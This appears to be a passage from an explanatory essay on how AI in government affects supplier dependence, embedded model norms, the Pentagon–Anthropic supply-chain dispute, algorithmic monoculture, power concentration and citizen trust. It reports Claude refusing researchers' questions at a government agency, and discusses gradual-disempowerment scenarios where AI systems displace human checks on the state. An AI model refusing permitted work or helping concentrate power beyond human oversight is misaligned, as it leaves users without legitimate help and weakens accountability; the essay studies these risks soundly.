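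All this adds to the cost of leaving, which roughly measures the supplier's power. Suppose the benefit agency would have to spend €4 million to convert its records, retest every rule, retrain staff and run two systems side by side for a few months. Over a five-year contract, that is €800,000 a year, so the current supplier can charge up to that much more than an equally good rival before the agency gains anything by switching.

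The supplier can also use that advantage to refuse requests. If it won't say how often the system wrongly flags people with irregular earnings, the agency will accept the refusal unless the answer is worth more than €800,000 a year to the agency. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want governments to require portable data, common technical standards and systems that let an agency replace one model with another without rebuilding the work around it. If these terms reduced the cost of leaving to €500,000, the supplier's advantage would fall to €100,000 a year. An agency has the best chance of getting such terms before it signs, when several companies still want the contract.

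### Whose norms does a general-purpose model follow?

A whole government may use the same language model for many tasks, whereas a fraud score does only one. The model's developer normally trains it to follow a model specification, also called a constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, what it should refuse and how it should handle contested subjects. A government that acquires the model may acquire these norms with it, a risk that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call "normative centralization".

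They compare the influence of a model's built-in norms with older forms of dependence. A country that loses access to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments, knows someone is pressuring it. Governments can apply similar pressure by restricting access to advanced chips, and companies by restricting access to cloud computing. Norms inside a model work differently, because the buyer loses no access and may never notice their influence. Even a model that follows its specification perfectly can be a problem for a government whose values differ from the developer's.

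Suppose the claimant on the welding course asks the benefit office's chatbot whether she should appeal. One developer may have trained its model to be cautious about legal questions, so the chatbot suggests consulting a lawyer, whom she can't afford. Another developer's model might reply that the course is arguably a way of seeking work and offer to draft the appeal. A developer's decision about how to train its model could easily affect how many people appeal, even though no legislature made that decision.

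The agency could fix this with one sentence in the chatbot's instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that buyers can often customise models with such instructions or further training, and that developers revise their specifications in response to competition, regulation and political pressure. They are therefore concerned with defaults, which matter most where an institution lacks the skill or authority to change them, and don't claim that developers export a single fixed ideology. A small town probably can't test a chatbot on hundreds of awkward questions, as a national tax authority probably could.

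Their argument is plausible but still mostly theoretical. They cite research by Buyl and colleagues, who found that language models reflect the ideological commitments of their creators. This shows that the defaults differ between developers, but not that any government has decided cases differently as a result. Researchers could test for that effect by giving the same files to officials who use different models.

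Published specifications also have an advantage over the norms officials pick up from colleagues or consultants, because anyone can read and criticise them. The public could even help write them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that models trained on constitutions drafted by representative samples of the public performed about as well on safety as models with the developer's own constitution, and showed less bias. The researchers would let different countries draft different constitutions, though each country would still have to decide who takes part.

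### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over these questions led to a lawsuit in the United States. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", after which the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This chronology comes from the appeals court's opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

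Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Washington court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic had hostile intentions.

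The courts also described the department's motive differently. The California judge found that the department wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The majority in Washington found no connection between the order and Anthropic's public statements about AI safety, and attributed the order to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that the Washington court accepted as showing a supplier could constrain the military. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version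 of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The firm adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

This is modest evidence of harm, but it gives the fear about embedded norms some basis. The people using Claude ran into limits its developer had chosen, and they depended on the developer to change them.

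The case for the department is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use the armed forces. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks". He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two prohibitions the court described. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes the interview, also repeats CNBC's report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. If so, the department found it hard to stop using a supplier it considered dangerous.

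The case against the department is that it did much more than choose another supplier, since its order can also force contractors to stop using Anthropic's products in their military work. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the department had announced its decision before completing the required review. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that developers cannot promise safeguards if the Pentagon may exclude them for any safeguard it dislikes. The majority in Washington accepted that the department had skipped mandatory procedures, but considered the error harmless.

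Anthropic has asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposes the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it decides, the California injunction blocks one designation and the other remains in force.

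The dispute supports both fears to some extent. A company tried to set limits that Congress had not, and a minister then used procurement law against the company for refusing his terms. Congress could settle the underlying question by deciding what the military may do with AI. Until then, which side is stronger depends on the customer. The Pentagon could threaten a large part of a supplier's business, but a city that objected to a developer's terms would probably have to accept them.

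### When every office uses the same model

The Pentagon could at least turn to other AI companies. If many public bodies choose the same company, their applicants face what computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture. Suppose a benefit agency, a housing office and a council's hardship fund each wrongly refuse 10% of eligible applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 100 of every 100,000 eligible people who apply to all three get nothing. If all three use one model that always makes the same mistake about the same person, 10,000 get nothing. An auditor who examined each office separately would find a 10% error rate in both cases.

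*Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. In the example, the result is 100. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably produced more shared failures, but results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted that model.

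Monoculture can do damage even when the shared system is better than what it replaced. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model of firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank applicants with its own evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm that all the firms share. Each may sensibly choose the algorithm, yet the firms can make worse hires overall than if they had kept their own evaluators. Separate evaluators make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one firm underrates has a chance at another. Public benefits differ from jobs because one person's success doesn't always prevent another's, but a second office that judges cases separately can still catch the first one's mistakes.

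Buying from different companies may not restore that independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Test questions aren't benefit claims, so the figure doesn't measure how many people a government would wrongly refuse. But it suggests that a government that uses several suppliers should check whether their models get the same people's claims wrong.

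Uniformity is desirable when a refusal is correct, since the law should treat the same facts the same way everywhere. Human officials can also share a prejudice against the same group. Uniformity is riskiest when one institution is supposed to check another. If an agency used a model to refuse claims and a tribunal used the same model to summarise the appeals, the tribunal could easily overlook facts the agency had missed.

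### Has anyone become less dependent?

Governments have depended on computer companies for decades, sometimes severely. From 2004 the British tax authority bought most of its computing through a single contract called Aspire. By March 2014 it had spent £7.9 billion on the contract, according to the National Audit Office. The tax authority eventually ended the contract and took much of the work back. So a government can recover from dependence, though it may need many years and a lot of money.

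A coded rule or a risk score from a contractor raises much the same problems as that earlier outsourcing. General-purpose models also carry their developer's norms, and they give a few companies influence over many unrelated public bodies at once. Taking the work back is also harder, since most countries can't train a leading model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see openly released models as a partial answer, because a government can run and adapt them on its own computers, and one capable country could do this for its neighbours. They also expect many agencies to stay with the large companies, which offer better support and contractual guarantees, and they note that the chips would still come from a few suppliers.

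Contract terms and laws are beginning to address the cost of leaving a supplier. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, prohibits cloud providers from charging customers for switching. This should reduce the cost of moving records, but an agency would still have to pay to retest its rules and retrain its staff.

Public institutions that build their own AI systems can still depend on private companies. The British government built a tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations, but Privacy International notes that it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre went further by releasing Apertus, a language model with open weights and documented training data. Swiss agencies could use it without a foreign developer's permission, although the computer that trained it relies on Nvidia chips.

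The Indian state of Kerala has tried public development for longer than most. Its work on open-source software helped prompt India's national open-source policies of 2015, according to the EU's open-source observatory, OSOR. In February 2025 the state's education minister announced that KITE, a public body, would develop a state-owned AI engine for schools that year (Onmanorama, 2025). By June, Kerala's IT agency and its Digital University had introduced several AI projects, and the agency planned a single platform for up to 104 government services (Onmanorama, 2025).

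These projects show that a state government can build AI services itself. They don't yet show that Kerala depends less on suppliers, because the state may own the engine but still rely on a company for the model it runs on. KITE could test this by replacing that model with another and recording how long the change took, what it cost and which services stopped working.

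## Can leaders use AI to govern without the cooperation of others?

An agency that can replace one company's model with another depends less on its suppliers. Automation can also make political leaders depend less on their own officials, soldiers and taxpayers. Some scholars find this more alarming, because people can limit a leader's power by withholding help the leader needs.

### Why refusal matters

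Suppose a minister wants the benefit agency to unlawfully stop payments in a region that votes for the opposition. If a thousand caseworkers decide the claims, the minister needs most of them to cooperate. Some would refuse, others would delay, and somebody would probably call a journalist. If software decides the claims, the minister needs cooperation only from the few people who can change the software.

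Suppose also that each person has a 5% chance of objecting, whatever the others do. At least one of the thousand caseworkers is practically certain to object, but there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten engineers will. This comparison is too simple, because one refusal often encourages others. An engineer who refuses may also block the order everywhere, while a caseworker blocks it only for her own claimants. But a minister can find ten loyal engineers far more easily than a thousand loyal caseworkers.

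*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning from officials to the whole population. It draws on Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed taxes, labour and military service from them. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to run schools, one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces.

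Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of broad taxation, as an example of what happens when leaders need less cooperation from others. They cite research that found weaker democratic accountability in such states. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one. Income that doesn't come from citizens may keep a democracy from developing without destroying one that already works.

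### From gradual disempowerment to the unitary executive

Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. People influence these societal systems explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because the systems cannot run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

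AI could weaken citizens' implicit influence over the state in three ways. If AI produces most of the economy's output, a government can tax AI profits and has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive. If machines do the work of police and soldiers, the government no longer has to worry that its forces will refuse to fire on a crowd. And if AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens may need AI to understand it, and politicians may ask AI what to enact and what existing law says.

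The milder possible outcome is "relative disempowerment", in which crime falls and public services improve, but citizens can no longer do much to change what the state does. In "absolute disempowerment", the state treats people as an inconvenience and they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to move in this direction anyway, because rival states will do so and because replacing staff with software saves money and removes people who might challenge their superiors on grounds of conscience.

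The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a state that doesn't need people's work will ignore them. Pensioners supply little labour and no soldiers, yet parties compete hard for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners are safe because the state still depends on workers, who have pensioner parents and expect to retire themselves. No country has yet had a government that needs almost nobody's work, so there is no direct evidence of how much influence voters would keep under one.

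Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make a related argument that AI could concentrate power without completely replacing people. They use the sociologist Michael Mann's division of social power into economic, ideological, military and political sources. In the past, people who lost influence through one source could often use another. When the rich captured a government, for example, the threat of unrest could force concessions. AI could weaken citizens in all four areas at once, so that strikes, protests and refusals to serve all become less effective.

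Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Robinson's view that democracy is stable only if the state's capacity and society's capacity to check it grow at roughly the same pace. AI could upset that balance without making officials or workers useless, if a government gains new ways to watch people faster than courts, unions and journalists gain ways to watch the government.

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) is about the American presidency. Under the unitary executive theory, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues that the real obstacle to this control has been practical. The executive branch has nearly three million employees, and a president can follow perhaps 30 issues closely. Officials can delay an order, misread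 it or never learn what the president wants.

Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this obstacle. Staff could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and recommendation against the president's predicted wishes. The model's predictions would in effect become the president's opinions, even on subjects the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits. Officials would lose the discretion they now have over the many questions that never reach the White House.

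He describes four other mechanisms, which expand a president's powers rather than the president's control over how officials carry them out. AI-enabled attacks could justify permanent emergency powers. Software could find every violation of a law, whereas prosecutors now have to choose which ones to pursue. The government could flood public debate with its own messages. Secret military systems could act before anyone outside the executive branch knew.

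Law enforcement is the mechanism most similar to benefit decisions. Legislators often set harsh penalties because they expect officials to pursue only serious cases. Rozenshtein imagines software that flags everyone who overstays a visa, with immigration officers carrying out whatever it orders. Each action might be legal, but together they would be far harsher than Congress intended. A president could even argue that the duty to carry out the laws requires such full enforcement, since a lack of staff would no longer excuse leniency.

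His fear about presidential control has gained some legal support since the lecture. In an interview with Gultasli, Huq said the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals, *Trump v. Slaughter*, embraced the unitary executive theory. He added that federal prosecutors who face dismissal had come under immense pressure to bring cases against people the president regards as opponents, including the former FBI director James Comey. That pressure doesn't require AI, because a president who can dismiss officials can punish them for refusing. Software might let a president avoid asking them.

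Huq also noted that state and local governments run American elections. A president who wanted to control those elections would have to overcome thousands of officials who don't work for the federal government, and neither dismissals nor federal software would remove that obstacle.

### How capable would the AI have to be?

The three arguments make very different demands on the technology.

| Argument | Who loses the power to refuse | AI it requires |
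|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Systems that outperform people in almost every role, which do not yet exist |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | The same groups, to varying degrees | Current systems at first, with larger effects as AI improves |
| Rozenshtein | Federal officials and prosecutors | Current tools, or tools available within a few years |

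Rozenshtein's claim about current tools is more convincing for some tasks than for others. Language models can already sort millions of emails by topic or tone. Predicting what a president would decide about a question he has never considered is much harder, especially if he changes his mind often. But the prediction may not have to be accurate to affect how officials behave. If they know that software scores their memos for loyalty, they might stop writing anything that could score badly.

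Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that autonomous weapons are still largely in development, so the military part of their argument is mostly a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues' whole argument depends on forecasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, including theirs, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving before it could replace most workers and soldiers, governments would still need them.

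Replacing people would not be enough to prove disempowerment either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that people who delegate a task may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A benefit agency that automates claims can reverse the delegation if it keeps enough trained staff to take the work back, but reversal becomes much harder if it dismisses them.

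### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best quantitative evidence that AI helps a government control its population comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether local unrest led police to buy facial recognition and whether these purchases reduced later unrest. They took 9,267 incidents from 2014 to 2020, including protests, public demands and threats, from a database that extracts events from news reports. They also found 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies among almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

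A growing city might have both more unrest and more software purchases by the police, even if neither causes the other. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy software. The researchers used an algorithm to find the combinations of weather conditions that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. If purchases rise after unrest that the weather helped to cause, the unrest is probably the reason.

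When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) was one standard deviation higher, police purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The estimate based on weather was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. Purchases increased only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

To find out whether the technology worked, Beraja and colleagues compared how much weather that favoured unrest increased it in different prefectures. Such weather had about a quarter less effect where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial-recognition contracts, leading to about six extra incidents, for example, instead of eight. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without facial recognition had no clear effect.

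Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This finding is the most relevant to officers' power to refuse orders, because it suggests that police needed fewer people on the streets to control a crowd. But Beraja and colleagues did not measure whether officers refused orders, so the study can't show that AI replaced reluctant officers.

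The companies benefited too. Two years after their first contract with police in a prefecture with recent unrest, they had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, a rise of 49%. Some of this software was for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because the government buys technology to help it keep control and its purchases fund better technology.

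The evidence that unrest leads to purchases of facial recognition is stronger than the evidence that these purchases suppress unrest. The weather varied by chance, but the amount of facial recognition in each prefecture did not, so places with more of it may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested some of these explanations and found that AI bought by agencies outside public security had no similar effect, and that neither past unrest nor local leaders' career incentives explained the result. Still, the main estimate only just reaches conventional statistical significance in some versions. Beraja and colleagues also state that AI is not the main source of China's political stability.

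The results may not apply to democracies. Chinese police who identify a protester can detain or intimidate him, and a court is unlikely to stop them. In a democracy where protest is legal, attending a march is less dangerous even if the police know who is there. People who stay at home can also vote against the government, and newspapers can report what the police are doing. These differences depend on working institutions, so the Chinese evidence would become more relevant if a government had already weakened its courts and press.

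### Plans and practice in three governments

The United Arab Emirates announced the most ambitious plan in April 2026, saying that AI agents would run half of its government services within two years. In a critical article for Project Syndicate, Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian digital minister, quote the plan's description of AI as an "executive partner" that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time". They write that the government will judge ministries by how quickly they adopt AI and how well they master it.

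The announcement alone does not show how many decisions software now makes without an official. "Half of services" could mean half of all benefit and residency decisions, or many routine tasks such as renewing a licence. How the government judges its ministries may matter more than the target, because a minister who delays a system over safety concerns will look like a poor performer. The country is also a poor test of democratic decay, since it is not a democracy. Its rulers have oil revenue and levy no personal income tax, so they already depended less on taxpayers before AI arrived.

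In Albania, a democracy, the best-known experiment with AI in government changed less than the publicity suggested. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a digital assistant, as a "minister" for public procurement and said it would keep corruption out of government contracts. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that the government had formally given Diella the task of managing procurement processes, but that in practice it was a supervised workflow tool and the appointment did not fully transfer authority to a machine.

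Diella is weak evidence that a leader can govern without officials, because officials still supervise it. But the idea behind it resembles Rozenshtein's fear, since Rama offered software as a replacement for people he considered untrustworthy. Whoever writes the criteria for a contract can still write them to suit a particular bidder, even though software can't take a bribe. If fewer officials handle each contract, fewer people could notice this favoritism.

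The United States has gone further in using AI on its own officials. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees, offering to pay them for several more months if they resigned. Rozenshtein reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. DOGE later asked employees to list what they had done that week and, on his account, used AI to judge whether their work was essential. He points out that Meta could not refuse to take part, because anyone can run Llama on their own computers. Anthropic had at least been able to object to the Pentagon's terms.

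Rozenshtein's lecture does not show that anyone lost a job because of an AI rating. His warning that the same method could detect disloyalty is a reasonable inference about what the technology can do, but he gives no evidence that DOGE used it that way. The government could also have made its resignation offers and dismissals without AI. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, May 2026) still described AI replacing federal workers as something that would happen "sooner or later".

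The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had built an AI tool to help eliminate half of about 200,000 federal rules. The housing department had already used it to decide on more than 1,000 sections of regulations in under two weeks. The goal of eliminating half the rules was a proposal, and the White House said it had not approved a single plan. After officials choose which rules to repeal, each repeal normally needs the same public consultation as a new rule, and courts can overturn it.

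The tool still removes a source of delay. Reviewing a thousand sections used to require many lawyers who knew why the rules existed, and some of them would have objected. If a few political appointees can prepare the same list with software, objections have to come later, from the public or a judge.

### When officials should not be able to refuse

Losing this power to object is not always bad for democracy. Suppose voters elect a government that promises to count welding courses as seeking work, and the legislature passes the change. Caseworkers who think claimants are lazy might keep refusing those who take the courses. Voters didn't elect these caseworkers and can't vote them out, yet the caseworkers would be blocking a policy the voters chose. Software would apply the new rule from the first day.

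The argument that unelected officials shouldn't block an elected leader is a good one when the order is lawful and someone other than officials can stop unlawful orders. That requires courts that act before the damage becomes permanent and a legislature willing to confront the leader. The argument is weak when officials refuse because an order breaks the law. A caseworker who refuses a minister's order to cut off opposition voters' benefits is enforcing the decision of a legislature that was also elected.

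Rozenshtein defends official resistance more broadly, suggesting that slow procedures, professional independence and expert dissent may protect Americans from tyranny. This is less convincing than a defence of the power to refuse illegal orders, because slow procedures also protect bad officials and bad policies. He mentions AI designed to refuse illegal instructions, which might preserve the protection against illegal orders without the delay. But he acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means. Somebody would also have to stop the leader from replacing the model with a more obedient one.

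Supporters of central control can go further and claim that it makes leaders more answerable. A minister whose instructions determine every result can't blame officials for a policy's failures, so voters know whom to punish. The US Supreme Court has used similar reasoning to defend presidential control, noting that only the president and vice president are "elected by the entire Nation". Rozenshtein rejects this argument. He says it leads to the absurd conclusion that software copying the president's preferences into millions of decisions would be the height of democratic accountability.

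Central control would improve accountability only if voters could find out what the system did in the leader's name. If its actions are secret, the leader gains control without taking the blame. The leader would also have to accept responsibility for everything the system does. That is doubtful if a model generates opinions the leader never held, because he can say that it misinterpreted him. Finally, voters would need a fair chance to remove the leader, which they lose if he uses the same control to prosecute his opponents.

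Elections are a crude check on how leaders use AI. A voter has one vote to judge the economy, foreign policy and several million automated decisions, and an American president in a second term can't run again. A benefit claimant needs somebody who can stop an illegal order before the next election.

Logs might provide some of that protection. A minister who wants caseworkers to target a region can tell their manager in a private conversation, and investigators may never prove it. An instruction to software has to exist in some form, and a well-designed system records who changed it and when. The decision records that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend could expose an abuse that would have stayed hidden in a human office. For example, a log could show that the minister's staff added a postcode to the benefit software the day before payments stopped.

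The minister's staff must not be able to edit the log or switch it off, so an independent body should hold a copy. Auditors, courts or legislators also need a legal right to read it. In Rozenshtein's example of military AI, these safeguards can fail because officials can classify the records, and even a reader with access may not understand why the system acted. Responding to Rozenshtein, DiNapoli (2026) warns that an AI model centred on the Oval Office could also reshape presidential records.

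Finally, somebody has to act on what the log records. Huq told Gultasli that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision gave presidents almost absolute immunity from criminal prosecution, and that in practice it probably shields many of their subordinates too. If so, even a perfect record of an illegal order would be useful mainly to voters, journalists and Congress. They would see it only after the software had carried out the order, whereas a caseworker who refuses can keep the payments going while the courts decide.

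## Do citizens come to expect less of government?

Voters, journalists and legislators will act on the record of an illegal order only if they still expect the government to answer for what it does. Some scholars fear that decisions made with the help of AI could weaken this expectation. Suppose the claimant on the welding course asks why her payments stopped and gets a letter that explains nothing. She asks again, gets the same letter and gives up. The next time her payments stop, she doesn't ask, and neither do the friends she told about it when theirs stop. Officials who used to spend part of each week answering such questions stop preparing answers because nobody asks.

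This claim is much stronger than the claim that people dislike AI. For it to be true, citizens would have to stop asking for reasons, appealing or voting because they had received decisions that nobody could explain. Officials would have to stop giving reasons that they would otherwise have given. To count as a change in a country's political norms, this behavior would also have to spread beyond the people and offices where it began.

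### Trust, legitimacy and behaviour

Researchers usually study this question by asking people how much they trust a decision-maker or how legitimate they find a decision. Trust is the belief that an agency will act competently and in good faith. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that the agency had the right to decide as it did, even against one's own interests. It concerns people's opinions, unlike the moral standard that Danaher applied to algocracy. Both beliefs are distinct from behaviour, such as appealing, complaining or voting.

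Trust, perceived legitimacy and willingness to appeal can change independently. One claimant who is refused a benefit may appeal because she distrusts the agency, while another trusts it so much that she assumes the refusal must be right. A third may think the whole system illegitimate but do nothing because she is busy finding money for the rent. What people trust also matters. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Trust* (Fink-Hafner and Kaišić, 2025) warns against confusing public trust in general with political trust, which concerns the relationship between citizens, institutions and democracy. A claimant might consider the benefit software useless and still trust the tribunal.

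For the hypothesis about democratic decay, people's behaviour matters more than their opinions, because correcting a mistake takes an action such as an appeal, but almost all the experiments measure opinions.

### How people judge decisions made with software

In April 2019 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich gave 572 members of a German online panel one of three descriptions of how the EU sets its annual budget, in which politicians decided alone, software decided alone, or politicians passed a proposal made by software. Participants rated the process they read about on five-point scales. Software alone scored about 0.5 points lower than politicians alone on whether citizens could influence the decision, and about 0.35 lower both on the fairness of the process and on acceptance of the result. When politicians passed the software's proposal, the score for citizens' influence was still about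 0.26 lower, but the other two scores did not differ detectably from those for politicians alone. The panel was not representative of Germany, and its members had a low opinion of the existing process too, giving politicians alone only 1.9 out of 5 for citizens' influence.

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, found much the same when they asked 1,205 Germans about a more concrete decision, where to put wind turbines. Participants thought citizens had slightly more influence when humans decided without AI. The researchers detected no difference in how people judged the process or its results. Describing energy supply as a matter of national security did not make AI more acceptable.

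People therefore seem to object to software that decides alone, and much less to software that advises someone they can vote out. That is reasonable, but it means public opinion would give little warning of displacement in the loose sense, where officials keep their legal powers and approve whatever the software proposes. Participants might have answered differently if they had learned that the politicians never rejected a proposal.

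Some people even prefer decisions made by software. Lünich and colleagues cite earlier studies in which participants considered automated decisions fairer than human ones, and others that found the opposite or no difference. In one of these studies, people rated AI as more competent when the US tax authority used it.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, came closer to measuring what people expect of the state. Each of their 1,198 British participants read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some descriptions had humans doing the work, and others had AI doing it with clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits but warned that the government could become dependent on AI, that AI's decisions were hard to understand, or that people might be unable to challenge them.

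Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling that people were losing control over government by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. A survey that measured only trust would have missed the second effect. With any of the three warnings, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. The share of participants above the midpoint of that scale rose from 45% to 82% after the warning about dependence.

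These are large effects, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. One group read a warning about AI, while the other read an ordinary description of human officials rather than a similar warning about, for example, caseworkers who lose files and can't explain their refusals. Some of the effect may come from reading any bad news about government.

In a pre-test, Wuttke and colleagues also asked 301 people whether they could effectively challenge a state decision if the state treated them unfairly. Those who had read that AI decisions were hard to challenge agreed 0.9 points less. This resembles the first step towards resignation. However, they had just read that challenges were difficult, and none of them had to decide whether to appeal. Someone who has lost her income may appeal even if she expects to fail.

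People who depend on benefits may also judge automation differently from other people. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* describes an experiment in which 987 Americans, a fifth of them claimants, chose between a public servant who took eight weeks to decide a claim and an AI that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more people. Both the speed and the extra errors influenced the choices of participants who answered for themselves. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that claimants were more sceptical of AI than non-claimants across surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' trust in AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. Most voters and legislators are not claimants, so they could easily approve a system in the mistaken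 belief that the people subject to it are content.

### Any explanation may do

If unexplained decisions lower people's expectations, explanations should raise them. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested this with two invented cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, and some of the increase extended to the human decision-maker. The effects differed between the two cases, so they may depend on how much discretion a decision involves. *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) confirmed that explanations increase trust but, unlike the original, found that access to the algorithm mattered too. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replications, classes the outcome as mixed.

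The quality of an explanation may affect citizens' trust less than one would hope. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on software that the police use to make recommendations to citizens. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that told people exactly what to do to get the result they wanted. The researchers concluded that explanations of any form strengthened trust and trust-related behaviour, and they suggest that people may simply appreciate that the government made an effort.

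This is good news for agencies that explain their decisions honestly, but more worrying when agencies use language models to write refusal letters, because the stated reasons may not be the real ones. If claimants respond to the effort to explain a decision rather than to the content of the explanation, such letters could make them more trusting and less likely to appeal, so that they stop questioning the agency without feeling resigned.

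### What welfare offices teach people about politics

There is better evidence that dealing with an agency can change how people behave in elections. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the effect that a programme's treatment of people has on whether and how they later take part in politics. Payments from a programme can affect participation, because people with more money find it easier to take part. What people learn about government from their treatment can also affect it.

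Joe Soss examined the second effect in a 1999 study of recipients of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, formerly the main American cash benefit for poor families. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) summarises his finding that the programme reduced voting because recipients came to feel that the political system did not respond to people like them, a feeling political scientists call low external efficacy. Recipients were more confident in their own abilities than other citizens, because they were proud of having learned to deal with a difficult bureaucracy, but this confidence did not make them more likely to vote.

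Hirvonen and colleagues used a national experiment to test policy feedback. From January 2017, Finland gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month for two years, whether or not they looked for work. Another 173,222 unemployed people stayed on ordinary benefits of about the same value and could face sanctions if they stopped looking. Among those on ordinary benefits, 36% voted in the municipal elections. The unconditional payment raised turnout by about three percentage points on average, and by six to eight points among people who vote only sometimes. The effect was still present in national elections after the payments ended.

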